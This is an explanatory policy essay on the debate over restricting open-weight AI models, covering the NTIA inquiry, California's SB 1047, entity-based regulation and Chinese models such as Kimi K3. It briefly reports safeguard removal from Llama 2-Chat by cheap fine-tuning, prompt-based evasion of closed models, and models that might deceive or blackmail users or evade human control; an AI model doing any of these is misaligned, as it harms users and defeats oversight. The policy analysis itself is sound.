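# The case against restricting open-weight AI models made by writers at R Street, the Abundance Institute and the Mercatus Center

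## Open-weight models, the three think tanks and the federal inquiry of 2024

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B are early examples. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

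Since 2024, writers at three American think tanks have argued that government should not license open-weight models or limit their release. Licensing here means requiring developers to get official approval, or certify safety, before training or releasing a model. The best known of these writers are Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Dean Ball, who worked at the Mercatus Center in 2024 and is now at OpenAI. They hold that government should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, that open weights help competition and innovation, that openness makes the country more secure, and that free-speech law protects people who publish weights. Much of the case against them is based on the fact that nobody can take weights back after they are released.

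### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model answers a question by doing arithmetic on its weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The developer sets their values during training by running the model through a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights as it goes. Training takes a great deal of data and computing power, but it produces a file that is easy to copy.

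*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the federal government's official account of what follows from publishing a model's weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, issued the report at the end of an inquiry into the subject. Publishing the weights lets other people change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model, costs far less than training a new one. A company can use it to teach a model a new language or a specialist field, but it can also be used to remove safeguards. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety features from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, for instance with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer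 of a closed model can monitor the traffic and respond.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up the ability to see how people use it and to withdraw it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but everyone who already has the file can pass it on. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol built so that no single party can control the distribution. Release is therefore irreversible for practical purposes, although the largest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent a legal demand for removal. A small model on a laptop has no such operator. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines need not send its records to the developer, but the same privacy also hides misuse.

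AI models range from fully open to fully closed. A developer can publish everything, including the code and training data, or only the weights. Mistral's licence put no restrictions on use, while Meta forbade certain uses of Llama 2, such as spam. Some developers might give the weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages while they check for problems. Others offer a model only through a chat window or programming interface, and the most closed models are used only inside a company. The think-tank writers often say "open source" where "open-weight" would be more exact, since the training data and code may stay private.

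### Marginal risk

Much of the argument in 2024 was about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what closed models and existing technology such as search engines already pose. A chatbot that only repeats instructions anyone can find with a web search has almost no marginal risk, even if the instructions are alarming.

NTIA made this precise with three conditions. The danger must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the danger from other technology, including smaller AI models. When officials are considering restricting release, the danger must also come from future models, beyond what the weights already in circulation pose, because no restriction can recall those weights. NTIA added that none of this makes it wise to release an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist. Even so, under the last condition each release raises the baseline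 against which officials judge the next, so a series of slightly more capable models could add up to a large risk even if each one appears to add little.

The best short survey of marginal risk at the time came from twenty-one researchers, writing in a personal capacity, in comments to NTIA published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattack, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning, sexual images of real people made without consent, and sexual images of children. For the first six, they found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk, because the studies had skipped steps such as checking what existing technology already allowed. For sexual images of children, a complete analysis did show a marginal risk. The researchers' own preliminary assessment also found a considerable marginal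 risk for non-consensual sexual images of adults, and a low one for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools.

The researchers rightly did not treat the gap in the studies as evidence of safety. They called concern about misuse warranted and asked for more research. According to NTIA, people make these sexual images with models far smaller than the ones the government was asking about, so a limit on large models would not have addressed the harm with the best evidence.

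### The organisations and the writers

R Street and the Abundance Institute are non-profit organisations; Mercatus is a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. All three are market-liberal in the sense that their writers on AI presume that competition, reputation and the courts deal with most risks of a new technology better than requiring official approval in advance would. Chilson and a colleague, Logan Whitehair, set out this presumption in their comments to NTIA (*Public Interest Comment*, 2024), calling the market process the "base mechanism" for managing the risks of any technology and asking whether officials could ever gather enough information to improve on it.

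None of the three organisations names its donors in the federal filings discussed here, so the filings do not show whether AI companies help fund the work. Chilson and Whitehair did disclose that their institute had an interest in open-weight models because it was building its own AI tools on one, Mixtral 8x7B. Using it made donors' money go further and spared the institute from relying on companies whose policies it might want to oppose.

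Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, had served on the US Chamber of Commerce's commission on AI and had written *Permissionless Innovation*, a book defending technological freedom that Mercatus published. Chilson's book *Getting Out of Control* (2021) favours ex post enforcement, which imposes penalties or compensation after a harm, over requiring permission beforehand.

Ball managed a programme on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution until he joined Mercatus at the start of April 2024. AHI, an educational institute with Ball on its board, announced the move. From April to August 2025 he was a senior policy adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then became a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, and kept a non-resident post there when he went to OpenAI. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball gave 6 July 2026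 as his first day at OpenAI and described his job as leading a new team on policy for frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. His 2024 views on open weights predate his work for OpenAI, but his 2026 views need more careful reading because the company sells access to closed models.

### The inquiry and what the think tanks asked for

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that poses, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Its examples were models that help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about such models with widely available weights and to report with recommendations.

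NTIA opened the consultation with a request for comment in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024. Comments were due by 27 March, and the agency received 332.

R Street filed its comments on 20 March. In *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, Thierer (2024) asked the government for "technological agnosticism", favouring neither open nor closed models, since no one knows how much openness is best. He also pointed out that NTIA was now asking whether some AI systems were too transparent, after spending the previous year asking whether AI systems were too opaque.

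Thierer proposed voluntary standards instead of binding rules, modeled on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards. NIST convenes companies, academics and others, publishes guidance on which they broadly agree, and revises it in numbered versions. Thierer expected NIST's new AI Safety Institute to refine methods of testing advanced models in the same cooperative way, with law reserved for problems that these efforts didn't solve.

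However, voluntary standards reach only people who accept them. Even if a developer follows every recommended practice before release, someone else can then undo that work with cheap fine-tuning. Thierer acknowledged that constraining later uses of a released model would be hard. NTIA likewise noted that licences forbidding harmful uses can be hard to enforce.

The Abundance Institute filed on the last day. Chilson and Whitehair went further than Thierer and rejected any legal line between open and closed models. They argued that openness comes in so many degrees that any line would be arbitrary, and that it would be a poor guide to danger, which depends on what people do with a model. They accepted "open" as a description but opposed attaching separate duties to it. They wanted the law to target people who cause harm with AI, whichever kind of model they use, and warned that restrictions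 on publishing weights would raise First Amendment problems.

These positions had broader support in the docket, including from groups outside the market-liberal camp. R Street also signed a joint letter with Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups that asked NTIA to recognise the benefits of openness and be cautious about export controls. Chilson and Whitehair endorsed a letter from the same coalition.

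### NTIA's answer

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. For the time being, it recommended a monitoring programme instead of restrictions.

NTIA supported monitoring because researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after its release, when restricting it no longer helps. It proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning, because open-weight models tend to match them after a delay. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and urged the government to measure it. A shorter runway leaves officials less time to act on what they learn from closed models. Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated the delay at about a year and a half and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year,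 while Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

For each risk, officials would choose indicators and set thresholds in advance. When an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider acting, but they would restrict access to weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA wanted significant evidence before such a burdensome step, and told officials to ask first whether a measure other than restricting weights would work better. It illustrated the method with a grid for weapons, based on how much expertise a person would still need with a model's help and how hard the materials were to buy. If a model enabled someone with a specialised master's degree to build a weapon from materials on unrestricted sale, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If only people with doctorates could do it, the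 government should consider restricting only the materials. NTIA offered these cells as a template, not as actual thresholds. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

The think tanks got what they wanted on the immediate question. NTIA left developers free to publish weights, assessed their marginal risk, and expected that the most effective measures would often be downstream of the model. How much the think tanks influenced this outcome is doubtful, since Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla and the Stanford-affiliated researchers had also pressed for an analysis of marginal risk.

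NTIA and the think tanks disagreed about longer-term policy. NTIA considered a hands-off approach but rejected it because it thought this would leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them. Against the advice of Chilson and Whitehair, it kept open-weight models as a separate category. It also kept pre-release licensing as a possible response and was ready to require audits and disclosures where appropriate, which goes further than a voluntary standard. It departed from Thierer's neutrality in favour of open models too, by suggesting that the government might subsidise them.

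### From the NIST guidelines to the AI Action Plan

Ball joined Mercatus just after NTIA's deadline. He took up the subject that September, when the AI Safety Institute invited comments on NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidelines for managing the misuse of powerful models. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) wrote for himself, since Mercatus takes no institutional positions. He objected that a developer of open models could not comply with much of the draft. One objective was to prevent the theft of model weights, which makes no sense when anyone can download them for free. Of the draft's fourteen example safeguards, Ball counted nine as incompatible with open release and read a tenth as a hint not to release at all. The other four applied only to training before deployment.

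Thierer had named the same institute as a source of flexible, voluntary standards, and within six months it had drafted standards that open developers could not meet. Guidance without penalties can still disadvantage them if customers or courts come to treat it as the measure of responsible conduct. But the nine safeguards are incompatible with open release because they depend on control that the developer has given up, and leaving them out of the guidelines would not supply a substitute, which may weaken Ball's argument. Ball suggested adding guidance specific to open models, including new methods of making safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning.

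Ball also argued that powerful open models had been available for the institute's whole existence and that no major security incident had required them. This was fair evidence about the models of 2024, but the institute was less than a year old, and the record could not show what more capable models would do.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and on 23 July the White House released its AI Action Plan. Ball was the plan's primary author, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of his industry ties. The plan left the decision to release weights with the developer, as all three writers had wanted. It also committed the federal government to a supportive environment for open models, for the sake of start-ups, researchers and American influence over global standards. This encouragement went beyond the agnosticism Thierer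 had asked for in March 2024.

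## Regulating uses instead of models, and the dispute over state bills

The argument that Chilson and Whitehair made to NTIA for regulating uses instead of models has four premises:

1. A general-purpose model has more uses than any regulator could list.
2. Harm comes from particular uses, so information about harms and remedies is easiest to get at the point of use.
3. Existing law already covers many of these harms, whatever technology someone uses to cause them.
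4. People are responsible for their own acts and not for what others do with their tools.

They concluded that government should penalise misuse and compensate victims afterwards, under the same rules for open and closed models. Their example is a lender who uses a model to discriminate against racial minorities, which is already illegal. A court can examine the lender's loans, which an official writing rules for models could hardly have foreseen. They added that rules based on the kinds of harm the law recognises, such as injury, fraud and property damage, should stay useful as the technology changes, because those kinds of harm change slowly.

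This works well where a victim can identify the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer can afford to repay the loss. But the premise about responsibility is too simple, because courts also hold people liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrong. For example, a person who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk may have to pay for the crash. Whether publishing weights is careless depends on what the developer could foresee, and much of the dispute over California's 2024 bill was about how much foresight to demand.

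### The electricity analogy

Chilson and Whitehair compared AI models to electricity. Tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), licences for electricians, consumer protection law, product recalls and industry standards all deal with the harm electricity does in homes and businesses. Governments regulate power stations and transmission lines, often heavily, because of the hazards and unusual economics of generating and carrying power. Nobody expects a power station to prevent house fires caused by a customer's botched repair. They argued that rules for AI developers should likewise cover only the direct risks of developing a model, which they thought were smaller than those of generating electricity.

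The analogy shows that a government can regulate a general-purpose technology without making the supplier answer for every use. It gives less support to relying on penalties afterwards, because several of the listed measures, such as licensing electricians, apply in advance. Recalls work only if the manufacturer can get the product back or repair it, which nobody can do with published weights. A utility can also cut off a dangerous customer, so in this respect electricity is more like a closed model than an open one.

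The size of the possible harm is a more serious difficulty. Penalties deter people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, and compensation requires a defendant who can pay. Someone who uses a model to help release a pathogen may be neither deterred nor able to pay, and compensation cannot undo deaths. Enforcement after the fact is therefore not enough for the worst cases, which were the ones California's legislators had in mind, and a government has to reduce the risk beforehand. It could do so by controlling the materials instead of restricting the model, as NTIA's grid for weapons allowed.

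### SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train or could be expected to perform about as well on standard tests as models that did. Before training one, a developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability. The main examples were helping to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

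The definition included a form of marginal risk, since a capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. However, a capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer that could not certify safety had to be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it also had to prevent people from using the model, or any version derived from it, to cause one of these harms.

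Ball, who was still at the Hoover Institution, responded within days in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly throughout the United States. He argued that the performance-based test would cover start-ups as well as large companies, because developers of open models keep matching older, larger models with much smaller ones. He also argued that a developer could not rule out misuse of a model before training it. As an example, he showed GPT-4 writing a convincing email that asked the employees of a water treatment plant to reset their passwords. The model could not detect that the request came from a hacker, and the damage would depend on how well the plant protected itself.

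These were good objections to the first version. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards, its developer cannot promise to prevent every misuse of every derived version. But "all new open source AI models" was an exaggeration. A model well below the frontier was probably not a covered model, although part of the definition was vague enough to leave some doubt. Ball was also wrong that a developer who misjudged a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. The felony was perjury, which ordinarily requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false.

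### The amendments

Wiener narrowed the bill in stages, starting by dropping the performance test. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, called this a severe loss in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* because a developer who reached the same capability with less computing power would now escape the bill. A later version included a further condition that the computing power for training must cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

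On 1 July Wiener wrote to two critics of the bill, the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) described the bill's goals as both safety and innovation. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, he also made a concession on open models, promising that developers would not be liable for those that someone else had substantially fine-tuned. The promise addressed a real fault in the May version of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which defended the bill against what it called false claims, conceded that this version let someone alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking on the liability.

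Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open software and models, shared investors' and market liberals' concern for open models. They wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but thought the bill could still harm the open-source community.

Later that month Wiener accepted several changes that the AI company Anthropic had suggested. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that the changes removed the threat of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance instead. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies "controlled by" the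 developer, not those that other people had downloaded.

The final bill still went well beyond a use-based rule. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an independent audit every year. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for the bill said that a developer could publish the weights of any covered model after testing it and reaching a reasonable judgement about its safety.

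### When a stranger modifies a released model

An example shows what the bill would have meant for an open-weight developer. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A developer spends $150 million on training, tests the model and publishes the weights. A stranger then removes the safeguards with $200 of fine-tuning, much as Gade and colleagues did with Llama 2, and uses the model in a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid.

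The attack is a crime, but the stranger is not a "developer" and has no duties under the bill. Responsibility for the modified model stays with the original developer, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The bill defines a derived model so awkwardly that a lawyer might argue a cheap fine-tune falls outside the definition. The developer's tests still have to cover the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

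The developer would be liable only if California's attorney general showed that it had failed to take reasonable care and that its conduct had caused or materially enabled the harm. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $15 million in this case, and the attorney general could also seek damages.

Now suppose the stranger spends $50 million on fine-tuning. The bill treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the assumed price, $50 million buys 5 × 10^25 operations, so the stranger becomes the developer of a new covered model and must write a safety protocol, test the model and pay for audits. The original developer is no longer responsible for the result, although it should have considered in its own protocol whether someone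 might build a dangerous model from its weights.

Because both conditions had to be met, responsibility would shift at $30 million in this example. The $10 million threshold would matter only after computing prices fell by two-thirds. Either threshold is far above the cost of removing safeguards, so it would have given developers little protection against the kind of modification that most worried them.

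### What survived of Ball's criticism, and the veto

Ball's claim that the bill would outlaw open models no longer held after the bill was amended. The amendments removed most of the provisions the claim was based on, including the performance test, the threat of perjury and any duty to shut down other people's copies. They also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that Ball expected to charge developers high fees.

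A weaker version of Ball's point about prediction still held. A developer of open weights still had to judge, before release, what strangers might do with the model, and could not correct a mistake afterwards. If a model had dangerous capabilities and its only protection was safeguards that anyone could remove, reasonable care might well have required the developer not to publish the weights. Preventing such releases was the purpose of the bill, and whether that was a defect depends on how likely such models were. In a later post, *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that he was "not wedded to open-source frontier AI" and would change his views if new evidence appeared.

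In the same post, Ball argued that open-source software had flourished because developers could disclaim liability and publish without permission. He called the amended bill "a light attack" on these foundations and worried that heavier ones would follow. This is a much milder charge than saying the bill would effectively outlaw open models. A disclaimer of liability also binds only people who accept the licence, which the victims of a cyberattack have not done. Mowshowitz argued that a careless developer could already expect to lose a lawsuit after a catastrophe, so the bill's main addition was transparency. SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported continuing concern among other critics that developers of open models could be held responsible for later harms.

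Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message did not mention open models. Part of it resembled the argument for use-based rules, objecting that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and put strict duties on even the basic functions of large systems. But Newsom also objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so regulating only the most expensive could give the public a false sense of security. That is a reason to regulate more models, including many that developers release openly. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto was therefore only a partial victory for the think tanks' position. In a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener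 Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations.

### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball came to think that use-based rules were not enough for frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that some of the most worrying risks arise during training. For example, a model might learn to deceive people, and its users would have little chance of noticing. Rules about how people use a model would not address the danger that it will blackmail its own user.

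Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that legislators cannot foresee how increasingly capable models will be used. Chilson and Whitehair had used the same fact to support use-based regulation, but it counts against writing rules for each use in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. A company that merely advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. Chilson and Whitehair can answer this objection, since they wanted to penalise harms after they occurred instead of requiring paperwork beforehand. Deceptive models are harder for them to address, and their best reply may be that a fault learned in training is a direct risk of development, which the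 electricity analogy allows government to regulate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also objected to SB 1047's threshold for computing power used in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by working on them for longer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little computing power in training to be covered, so Newsom's warning about small models was sound on this point.

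They proposed regulating the organisation instead, such as any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. American law already regulates banks this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, but it regulates drugs one by one, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The paper did not choose among the possible duties on AI developers, which could range from disclosure to the close supervision that nuclear plants receive.

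Published weights fit this scheme badly. Rules for the organisation can govern how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it, but improving those procedures won't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The spending threshold would also leave out smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". They thought strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they favoured massive spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They treated this spread of capabilities as a possible future. But NTIA found that open-weight models tend to match the best closed ones after a delay, so the dispute over open weights matters most in the case their proposal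 leaves unresolved.

### Later state laws, preemption and the Senate talks

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closer to this approach than SB 1047 was. They mainly require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer can do both without controlling every copy of its model, although it will learn of fewer incidents if it has published the weights.

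Members of Congress have proposed preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported on another proposal, which would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. This is ex post enforcement, but it targets the tool's maker, and Chilson and Whitehair would not hold the maker responsible for a user's misuse.

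The Senate talks of September 2026 went further. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a dispute over who would run the safety tests.

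None of the reported terms singled out open weights. A power to block release is weaker than full licensing, since a developer could publish unless the government objected, but it conflicts with the rule that Chilson and Whitehair proposed in 2024. It would also matter more for open models, because the government could order a company to withdraw a closed model that turned out to be dangerous but would have to stop open weights before publication. A law that covered only the most advanced models would miss an open-weight model that reached a dangerous level of capability a year after those models did.

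By the end of September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

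## Whether open weights help competition and innovation

The think-tank writers also opposed licensing because they expected it to weaken competition. Their economic argument begins with the fact that a developer pays for training before it has any customers, while copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Training GPT-4, for example, cost OpenAI about $100 million. NTIA compared AI models to books and television shows because of this cost structure in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report, and warned that a few companies tend to dominate such markets.

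When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train their own. The Abundance Institute, for example, could build its tools on Mixtral 8x7B. Chilson and Whitehair expected companies across the economy to do the same. Once every company could get a good model, they reasoned, having one would no longer be an advantage, and companies would have to compete on how well they adapted it to a particular job. Profits would then move to computing services, private data and applications, which would spread the gains more widely.

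Licensing adds a second fixed cost, which a large company can spread over far more revenue than a small one. Thierer quoted a developer who warned that people working "from dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with licensing requirements. He also cited the founding researcher of Fast.AI, which works to widen access to AI, who feared that regulation would leave frontier AI to a handful of companies.

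A legislature can exempt small developers, as California tried to do with the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. But the exemption doesn't help a start-up that builds on a large company's free model if that company responds to the rules by keeping its next model private. The competition argument therefore depends mostly on whether large companies keep releasing free models, and they may stop for commercial reasons even without regulation.

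NTIA accepted that open weights could make the market for applications more competitive, but doubted that they would much affect competition among the largest developers. The weights do not come with the computing power and staff needed to train the next model. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on processors in 2024, while the proposed national research resource for AI would have received $2.6 billion over six years. Developers of open models also learn less about how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. NTIA added briefly that reliance on open models might reduce the incentive for expensive research, a point Ball emphasized much more two years later.

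### Foreign developers and the Falcon example

Thierer's other economic argument was that restrictions would make the United States lose talent and models without doing much to reduce the world's supply. American rules on open models bind American developers, while other governments keep investing in their own. Developers and investors also move to wherever the law treats them best, which he called "global innovation arbitrage".

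Thierer's main example was Falcon 180B, a model from a research centre backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. Meta had released Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), on 18 July 2023. Falcon, with 180 billion, followed on 6 September. He concluded that American supremacy in open models had lasted less than two months, "at least" as measured in parameters.

That qualification matters because size is a poor measure of capability. Performance also depends on the training data and the model's design. Chilson and Whitehair quoted a leaked memo in which a Google employee said that open-model developers were doing things with 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with 540 billion. A more recent example is GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in November 2026. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says it performs as well as models with two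 to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Falcon's size was therefore no evidence that the United States had fallen behind in capability. But it did show that a government-funded foreign lab could train a very large model and give it away, so the world did not depend on American companies alone for open models.

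The claim that regulation drives work abroad has less support. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, but the United States had never required licences, so licensing cannot explain China's lead. Leading American companies had chosen to keep their best models closed. Although the government had left developers alone, the United States still lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

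### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, in a front-end coding test by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost about 40 per cent less. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* noted that K3 generally trailed Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests.

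Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that this kind of computing shortage makes open release attractive. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own machines, and Moonshot can still sell access itself.

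K3, an open-weight model, was now competing with the largest developers' best products, which was more than NTIA had expected. American companies were already using Chinese models. The House committees attributed this to low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, the benefits Chilson and Whitehair had described.

However, K3's free weights came with costs and restrictions. Running the model well takes Nvidia hardware that costs $4 million to $6 million a rack, according to an analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026). Most users would have to pay a host to run it. When the weights came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that the licence required hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Seven providers were already offering K3,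 most of them at Moonshot's own price. These hosts did not have to pay to train the model, but competition among them had not yet brought the price down.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Ball thought K3 was about as good at coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a similar gap. The House committees cited an American developer's finding in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at cyberattack. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

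The best open models trailed the best closed ones by several months in late 2026, and the gap may widen again. The Business Times reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to overseas computing power.

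### Washington's response

Both sides in Washington used K3 to support their arguments. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, used it much as Thierer had used Falcon. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks said the danger was "bureaucratic controls" and companies seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield them from competitors.

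Other officials wanted to limit the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of Axios's reporting, described a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. An earlier idea was to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to those named on it. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved this step but the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

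On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Ball and Lambert doubted that distillation could explain much of K3's quality. If they were right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers without removing them as competitors.

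Two days later, thirty-two companies and industry groups published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, and said targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) named Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI among the first signatories. Google and Amazon also appear on Microsoft's list, but Anthropic does not. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many of them sell chips, hosting or applications, and cheap models increase demand for all three.

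On the day of the letter, the administration seemed certain to add Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). In September, three federal agencies accused Moonshot, Z.AI and four other companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). But Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that no Entity List action over distillation had followed by mid-October.

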